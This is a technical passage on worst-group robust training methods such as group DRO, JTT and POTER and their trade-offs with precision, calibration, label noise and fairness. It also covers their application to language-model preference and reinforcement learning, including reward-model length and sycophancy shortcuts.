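Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall because it measures the share of cases of a known class that the model recognises. Precision for the class "blond" is the share of people the model labels blond who are blond. A model can recognise more blond men by predicting "blond" more readily, but it will then mislabel more people with dark hair.

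Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision (the lowest precision of any class) across the models in their benchmark. They call this a fundamental trade-off. The table gives their results for ERM and group DRO when both training and validation data have group labels. They chose these models by test accuracy, so the worst-group scores are optimistic. The calibration error is explained below.

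| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6% → 89.0% | 76.4% → 61.5% | 3.3% → 8.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% → 70.6% | 57.8% → 49.6% | 8.1% → 12.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% → 76.0% | 76.0% → 74.7% | 8.1% → 9.8% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% → 78.6% | 60.7% → 70.9% | 12.9% → 9.1% |

The approximate counts here are calculated from the CelebA figures and the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report. Among 10,000 test faces, about 1,330 are blond. ERM recognises about 1,210 of them and wrongly labels about 370 other people blond. Group DRO recognises about 1,275 and wrongly labels about 800 others blond. It finds 65 more blond people but also gives some 430 more false labels. In CivilComments, half of the comments that the group DRO model flags as toxic are harmless.

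Waterbirds shows that the trade-off is not universal, but its result depends on the balanced test set. In the training proportions, the ordinary ResNet-50 from the first section is right about 94% of the time when it labels a bird a waterbird. On the test set, where half of the landbirds are on water, this precision is 64%. Correcting the shortcut raises precision on the test set because the network then labels far fewer landbirds on water as waterbirds. In the training proportions, the correction would probably lower precision, to about 81% if group DRO's error rate of 6.5% were the same in every group.

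Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is at least as high as worst-group accuracy, but precision has no such lower bound. Precision for a class falls as that class becomes rarer, even if accuracy on every group stays the same. Developers therefore need to estimate the group proportions in deployment before they can predict precision.

### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Yang and colleagues say it conflicts with worst-group accuracy because the two are negatively correlated. That wording is ambiguous, since a calibration error that falls as worst-group accuracy rises would be an improvement. Their full results show the conflict more clearly, as group DRO had a higher calibration error than ERM on three of the four datasets above.

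Good calibration is also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training, and choosing the lowest calibration error gave the worst results, with worst-group accuracy on average 17.9 points below the best available.

Reweighting can cause miscalibration directly, because the model learns probabilities for the reweighted data. About 15% of people in the CelebA training set are blond. Giving both classes equal total weight multiplies the odds of "blond" by about 5.7, so a face with a true probability of 15% gets a reported probability of 50%. Dividing the odds by 5.7 restores the original scale. Group DRO's weights change throughout training, so there is no single factor to divide by, and developers have to recalibrate on data that matches the deployment proportions. If they then apply a 50% threshold to the corrected probabilities,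 they may undo part of the gain in the worst group. They can avoid this by keeping the uncorrected model's decisions and using the corrected probabilities only to report confidence.

### When the labels are wrong

Group DRO treats a high loss as a sign that a group needs more weight. The loss may instead be high because the group's labels are wrong or its examples are inherently ambiguous. Suppose that a share η of the labels in a two-class group are flipped at random. Without memorising the flipped labels, no model can bring the group's average loss below

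$$-\eta \ln \eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$$

With 10% of labels flipped, this floor on the loss is 0.33, and with 30% it is 0.61. If the clean groups have losses around 0.11, a group with 30% of its labels flipped stays about 0.5 above them. After 1,000 batch updates with a step size of 0.01, the noisy group's weight grows to about 148 times that of a clean group that started with the same weight, although the extra weight no longer helps it. A large network can get below the floor by memorising the wrong labels, but its predictions on new cases then get worse.

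Label noise that affects every group equally does harm in another way if developers form the groups from the recorded labels. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels would make about 350 landbirds on land appear to be waterbirds on land, while only about 50 real waterbirds on land would keep the right label. About 87% of the group that most needs protection would then be mislabelled.

Error correction is even more vulnerable to label noise, because JTT upweights mislabelled examples. If 30% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped, JTT's error set could contain about 1,440 mislabelled examples, and with an upweighting factor of 100 the final model would train mostly on wrong labels.

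#### Trimming and baselines

Outlier-robust variants of DRO discard the examples with the highest losses before computing the loss to minimise, on the assumption that many are mislabelled. Minority examples also have high losses, so they risk being discarded too. Discarding 5% of the Waterbirds training set would remove 240 images, which is the total number in its two minority groups. Discarding the same share within each group is safer because it cannot remove a whole group, although it may still remove the rarest kinds of bird within one.

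Another remedy is to subtract a baseline from each group's loss, as in the excess-loss objective of Oren and colleagues. A noisy group whose loss is already close to the lowest it can reach then gets less weight than a clean group that can still improve, even if the clean group's loss is lower.

The baseline must be accurate, though, and small groups provide little data for estimating it. A baseline taken from a model that relies on the shortcut will be too high for the minority groups, so training will treat avoidable errors as inherent difficulty.

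#### Reweighting by optimal transport

Jo, Kim and colleagues, who also developed the hierarchical version of group DRO, avoid using losses to choose the weights. Their method, POTER, published in October 2026, compares the training data with a small reference set that has correct class and group labels. It works as follows:

1. Build the reference set from validation examples, usually only those from the minority groups.
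2. Compute the features φ(x) of all training and reference examples with a pretrained network that has not trained on the task.
3. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples' total weight onto the reference examples. Moving weight costs the squared distance between the features.
4. For each training example i, compute its dual potential f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had more weight.
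5. Give each example a weight that falls as f_i rises, balance the classes, cap the largest weights, and train once by ERM with these weights.

Before balancing and capping, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

where a smaller τ makes them more unequal. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land received about 10 times the average weight and landbirds on land about a third of it. A landbird on land that someone has mislabelled as a waterbird should also get little weight, because its features are far from those of real waterbirds on land.

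Moving weight works better than only measuring distance. Replacing step 3 with each example's distance to its nearest reference examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%. The researchers explain that many similar training examples can be close to the same few reference examples, whereas in optimal transport they have to share a limited amount of reference weight.

The table shows worst-group accuracies after random label flips. KNN-RAD corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours, then refits the last layer. END uses the model's uncertainty to find examples that are probably free of the shortcut. The results for END and JTT come from the END paper.

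| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | Waterbirds, 10% | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no flips | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 15.1% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

POTER does best on noisy Waterbirds, but on CelebA with 30% of labels flipped, its lead over END is well within the variation between runs. Its advantage is larger when only minority groups have wrong labels. Jo and colleagues report that when 60% of minority-group labels are flipped, POTER scores 78.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 7.5% for KNN-RAD. On CivilComments with 30% of labels flipped at random, POTER, KNN-RAD and a last-layer method that upweights high losses all scored about 63%. The researchers attribute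 the similar scores to class imbalance, which balancing the classes can correct without finding any hidden groups.

Two features of the experiments favour POTER. The researchers ran some of the competing methods themselves, using settings from those methods' original papers, which may not suit noisy data. They also included majority examples in the reference set when labels were flipped at random, but left them out when the noise was in minority groups. A developer who doesn't know where the wrong labels are would find that choice harder.

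POTER also depends on its reference set. On Waterbirds, about 60 reference examples were enough to reach 89.8% worst-group accuracy, but flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered it to 82.5%. POTER's average accuracy on clean data was still lower than ERM's, at 92.7% compared with 97.3% on Waterbirds and 91.2% compared with 94.9% on CelebA.

### Whether the worst group should decide

Yang and colleagues note that minimising the worst group's loss is the same as minimax fairness when groups are defined by an attribute such as sex or age. A model is fair in this sense if no other available model has a lower worst-group loss.

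One argument for minimax fairness is that average accuracy weights each group's errors by its size, even though a patient from a small group has as much interest in a correct diagnosis as one from a large group. Minimax fairness also doesn't require equal accuracy, which developers could achieve by making the model worse for everyone but the worst-off group. And when nobody knows the future mixture of cases, it gives the best guarantee that holds for every possible mixture.

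The main objection to minimising worst-group loss is that only the worst-off group's loss counts. Suppose that group A's labels are coin flips, so its loss cannot fall below 0.693. A model with losses of 0.693 on A and 0.05 on B has the same worst-group loss as one with 0.693 on A and 0.69 on B, even though the second model is much worse for B and no better for A. Group DRO can drift towards such an outcome because its weight concentrates on A, leaving B with little influence on training.

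In practice, training can also hurt the other groups without helping the worst one. In the MultiNLI experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, weighting the groups equally failed to help the worst group and lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.2%. The problem was the fixed weights rather than the minimax aim, since group DRO greatly improved the worst group on the same data.

Defenders of minimising worst-group loss can answer the coin-flip example with a tie-breaking rule. Among the models with the lowest worst-group loss, developers choose the one that is best for the second-worst group, then the third-worst, and so on. A simpler rule adds a small multiple of the average loss to the objective. Either rule selects the first of the two models above. Neither helps if a tiny gain for the worst group requires much worse results for other groups, because the worst group still has priority. Setting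 a baseline for each group reduces that problem, but it means accepting worse results for some groups.

A more flexible approach is to minimise the average loss while requiring every group to meet a minimum standard. On Waterbirds, for example, group DRO with a strong L2 penalty is at least 84% accurate in every group. Adjusting for group size raises that minimum to 90% but lowers average accuracy by the 2.9 points mentioned above. With this approach, developers have to defend the minimum they choose, but the people affected can see it and argue about it.

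Better features can also reduce the conflict between groups. Yang and colleagues trained an image model, ViT-B, on Waterbirds by ERM, without reweighting, from three starting points. Worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion.

The fairness argument applies less directly to many of the groups in this field. Landbirds on water are not owed equal treatment, so the only reason to protect them is that they may be more common after training. Even in CivilComments, each group combines an identity with a toxicity label. If the worst group is toxic comments that mention Christians, improving it means flagging more comments, which also removes some harmless comments written by Christians. A higher worst-group score therefore does not necessarily benefit the identity group. To apply minimax fairness to people, developers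 need to define the groups by identity and decide how much each kind of error harms them.

### Figures to report before deployment

Developers should report the following for both the ordinary model and its proposed replacement, on test data that played no part in choosing either:

- the accuracy of every group, with the number of test examples and a confidence interval;
- average accuracy in the training proportions, in the expected deployment proportions and with equal groups;
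- expected errors per 10,000 cases at deployment, by group and by type of error, including how many the new model prevents and how many it adds;
- the share of cases that the worst group would have to reach before the new model makes fewer errors in total;
- the precision of each class in the deployment proportions, and the calibration error of each group;
- the estimated share of wrong labels in each group, from a sample that people have checked by hand;
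- every group that does worse under the new model, and the minimum accuracy that the developers consider acceptable for it.

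## Applying worst-group training to language models

The language tasks so far have been classification tasks, in which each example has one correct label. A model that writes text can give many acceptable responses to the same prompt, so developers need other ways to define groups and measure loss. The table lists the main options.

| Stage of training | Groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | Topics, such as news and reviews | High when the model gives the actual next word a low probability |
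| Learning from preferences | Populations of annotators, such as countries | High when the model does not favour the response that annotators preferred |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Prompts with similar success rates | Based on the rewards of sampled answers |
| Reinforcement learning by parts of a response | None, since each part has its own weight | The same kind of loss, averaged over the part |

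None of these options records whether a shortcut points to the right answer. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that larger models still use shortcuts. It cites several studies where scale did not help, though all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

Two methods for training language models share the abbreviation GRPO. Group robust preference optimisation minimises the preference loss of the worst-off group of annotators. Group relative policy optimisation is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt, and it has no worst-group objective.

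### Groups of annotators

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on pairs of responses, using annotators' judgements of which response is better. Let y_w be the preferred response to a prompt x and y_l the rejected one. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before preference training. The loss on a pair is

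$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is a setting. At the start, h is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

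The robust version minimises the largest average loss of any group, using the same exponential weight update as group DRO. It samples pairs in proportion to group size, then multiplies the loss and the gradient by N/N_g, where N is the total number of pairs and N_g is the number from the group. Small groups are therefore sampled less often, but each of their pairs gets more weight.

The prompt also specifies which group the model is answering for, so the model can learn a different preference for each group. Without this information, a model can't bring both losses below 0.693 when two groups prefer opposite responses to the same prompt.

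In simulations with two groups, the robust method's advantage over inverse-size weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were the same size but differed in difficulty, inverse-size weighting gave both the same weight, so only the robust method helped.

Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on real data using Gemma-2B, a small language model, and survey answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each question, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random. They compared ordinary and robust versions of a DPO variant with a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between countries. If their group numbers follow the order above, the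 two worst groups were Egypt and Japan, so group size would have been a poor guide to which countries needed more weight.

This experiment shows that the method can make results more equal across populations, but it does not test whether the method stops a model from relying on a shortcut. The experiment also treats everyone in a country as if they held the same opinion. If 55% of people in a country choose one answer and 45% another, training can count the second answer as wrong.

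### Groups of prompts by difficulty

Group relative policy optimisation samples several answers to each prompt, checks them, and gives answer j an advantage of

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s}$$

where r_j is the answer's reward and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one of four answers is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero.

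Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, add a form of group DRO to this method:

1. For each prompt, estimate pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers is right, from recent attempts.
2. Sort the prompts into bins by this estimate, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. A prompt changes bin only when its estimate passes the boundary by a set margin.
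3. Keep a moving average S_b of the mean loss in each bin b.
4. Multiply the advantages of all answers in the bin by exp(ηS_b), up to a cap, where η is a step size.

They trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives pass@8 on benchmarks of mathematics and science.

| Model | Group relative policy optimisation | With bin weights | Gain in points | Relative gain |
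|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 4.9 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 7.4 | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 5.6 | 9.0% |

The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so selection may have inflated them. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, the success rate in the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

A second method by Panaganti and colleagues changes how many answers the model samples per prompt in each bin, while keeping the average at four and the prompt weights unchanged. It is based on a rule that sets the number of answers in proportion to the square root of the variance in a bin's gradient. For two equally common bins with variances of 1 and 9, the rule gives two and six answers per prompt, which lowers the total variance by 20%. The method's relative gains were 9.2% to 10.6%, close to those from bin weights. Much of the benefit may therefore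 come from using more computation where the model learns most from it, rather than from a worst-group objective.

The bin weights support this reading. In the run that the paper illustrates, most of the weight moved to prompts with an estimated pass@8 between 60% and 90%. If answers succeed independently, the model gets these prompts right on 11% to 25% of single attempts, so they are hard but not the hardest. In the lowest bin, single attempts succeed at most 1.3% of the time, so four sampled answers are nearly always all wrong. When they are, their advantages are zero, and giving the prompt more weight has no effect.

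A prompt's advantages average zero, so its mean loss at the start of an update is also zero, apart from a penalty for moving away from the original model. The loss used to set the weights therefore doesn't measure the failure rate either.

### Why difficulty bins are not shortcut groups

To expose a shortcut, groups must separate the cases where it gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one, whereas a difficulty bin mixes every cause of failure. Suppose a model fails on 400 of 1,000 problems, 50 because a familiar phrase suggests the wrong method and 350 because they need long calculations. If training raises the success rate on these 400 problems from zero to 50%, all 200 newly solved problems could be among the 350 that need long calculations. The model would then be much better at mathematics but would still rely on the phrase as much as before.

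JTT has the same weakness on MultiNLI, where most of the first model's errors were unrelated to negation words. Bins can also give weight to problems with a wrong answer key, because correct solutions to them are marked wrong.

Sometimes difficulty reveals a shortcut. Song and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had been shifted along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts and below 3% for all others. Binning these examples by success would separate common shifts from rare ones, but someone would have to check the bins' contents to know that.

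### Reweighting parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) reweights spans of text within a response. Its baseline, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), gives a separate reward for every token (a word or part of a word). The robust version splits each response at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, making at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, and then averages the loss within each span.

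One variant gives each span a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. The other minimises

$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\;\text{sd}(L)$$

where L̄ is the mean span loss, sd(L) is its standard deviation and ρ is 0.1, so the penalty is about a third of a standard deviation. At the start of an update, a token's loss is minus its advantage. High-loss spans are therefore those that did worse than expected, and both variants put more emphasis on discouraging them than on encouraging good ones.

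The table shows the accuracy of Llama3-8B after training on 10,000 mathematics examples. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH-500 competition problems and GPQA graduate-level science.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K in Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | 73.2% | 66.0% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| Exponential weights | 77.3% | 67.6% | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| Standard-deviation penalty | 78.7% | 66.8% | 22.4% | 27.3% |

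Each result comes from a single training run. The largest gain on MATH-500 is 22 of 500 problems (4.4 points), about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of errors are independent. The gain fell to 0.6 points when Jin and colleagues weighted whole responses instead of spans.

The Spanish results come closest to testing for surface cues, because translation changes the wording but not the arithmetic. Accuracy rose in both languages, but the gap between them grew from 7.2 points under RTO to 9.7 and 11.9 points under the robust variants. Like CVaR DRO, these methods use no information about which errors share a cause.

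### Length, style and agreement with the user

Many developers train a reward model on preference pairs to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model can treat length, formatting or agreement with the user as a sign of quality. A language model trained with DPO can learn the same shortcuts directly from the pairs.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to show that a group-robust loss reduces this reliance. In the closest test, *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) applied group DRO to DPO on two datasets and found little or no reduction. For the first dataset, they signed each response with a first name and simulated 60 annotators who favoured names coded as female and names coded as Black. These annotators fell into three classes, which served as the groups. The second, MultiPref, has 30,847 real judgements by 227 annotators,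 each of whom formed a group.

The table compares group DRO with the paper's own method, which adds a bias term for the attribute during training and drops the term afterwards. The smaller model is Qwen2.5-0.5B and the larger is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Female-coded names, 0.5B | Female-coded names, 8B | Tokens per answer, 0.5B | Tokens per answer, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.8% | 46.5% | 288.6 | 309.7 |
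| DPO | 96.4% | 96.7% | 384.5 | 378.2 |
| Group DRO | 92.7% | 94.5% | 389.9 | 381.4 |
| Bias term | 54.9% | 49.2% | 341.3 | 343.9 |

Group DRO removed 8% and 4% of the bias towards female-coded names that DPO had added, and none of the added length. It did somewhat better on names coded as Black, removing 11% and 18% of the bias. These results fit Ferrara and colleagues' explanation that reweighting groups can't correct a bias that every group shares. All three classes of annotators shared the bias towards female-coded names, but one class had the opposite bias on names coded as Black.

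The comparison favours the bias term because the simulated annotators voted according to the same formula that the method assumes. On real judgements, the bias term removed only about half of the added length.

#### What the groups should have been

These results show that annotators were the wrong groups for this purpose, but they leave open whether group DRO would work with better ones. The choice of groups changes the best bonus for a reward model that only adds a fixed bonus c to the longer response's score. In MultiPref, the longer response wins about 73% of the time. If every annotator prefers it at that rate, all annotator groups have the same loss, and the best bonus is 0.99 however the groups are weighted. The loss is then 0.316 on pairs that the longer response won and 1.306 on pairs that the shorter one won. If these two kinds of pair are the groups instead, the largest loss is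 smallest at c = 0, where both losses are 0.693 and the longer response gets no bonus.

Training against agreement with the user requires similar groups. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a reward gap between responses that agree with a user's mistake and responses that correct it can come only from pairs that compare one of each. Developers could therefore divide these mixed pairs by whether the agreeing or the correcting response was preferred.

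 A third group would hold the pairs in which both responses agree or both correct.

Balancing the data against a shortcut has a drawback when the shortcut is sometimes informative, as response length is when a question deserves a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that balancing the data by length made reward depend less on length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

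Annotators' judgements alone don't determine how much length should count. Ferrara and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward for an attribute, and subtracting it from every annotator's bias, leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged. The same votes are therefore consistent with length being valuable and with all annotators overrating it. Choosing between these explanations requires information from outside the data, as it does with the shape and colour of digits.

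#### Remedies that do not use a worst-group loss

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the preferred response to neutralise surface features such as formatting and wordiness, then measures how far the reward model's margin moves. Pairs whose margin moves a lot get less weight. For example, a pair whose margin moves by 0.6 without changing the model's preference gets a weight of 0.4. Group DRO would instead add weight to pairs that contradict the shortcut.

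On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. Random choice between two responses would score 50%, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance. Using weights fixed before training lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5%. Updating the weights more often gave better results, whereas frequent refreshing gave worse results in JTT.

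When the shortcut is agreement with the user, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 47% for an ordinary reward model, slightly below the 49% of random scores. Its method learns separate representations of quality and of the shortcut, and did substantially better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fits the relation between length and reward explicitly, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) trains on selected ties.

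Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another in language models too. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be affected when developers correct for length. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiments, a strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the rate of Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO.

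### What a convincing test would contain

Worst-group training first requires a set of response pairs for which the better response is known independently of the annotators who may share the bias. Experts could check facts and reasoning, or researchers could plant a shortcut in responses of known quality. The set should include many pairs in which the better response is shorter or plainer, or corrects the user, and some in which the longer response is better.

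Researchers would then train the same model on the same data in four ways: ordinary training, group DRO with annotator groups, group DRO with groups based on whether the shortcut agrees with the preference, and simple balancing of those same groups. Without the balancing comparison, they couldn't tell whether a gain came from the worst-group loss or from the group labels alone. Each method needs an equal search over settings and several training runs.

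Researchers should mainly report the reward model's accuracy in each group on new pairs and how much the reward changes when an edit alters only the shortcut. They should also measure both for shortcuts that the training did not target. Finally, they need to train a language model against each reward model and examine its answers, because a small remaining preference for length can grow during that training.

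A test of reasoning could pair problems that require the same steps but differ in whether a surface cue suggests the right answer. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems with a helpful cue and 50% of those with a misleading one. If training raises these figures to 88% and 58%, the model reasons better, but the gap is still 30 points. Only a smaller gap, without a fall in accuracy on the misleading problems, would be evidence that the model relies less on the cue.
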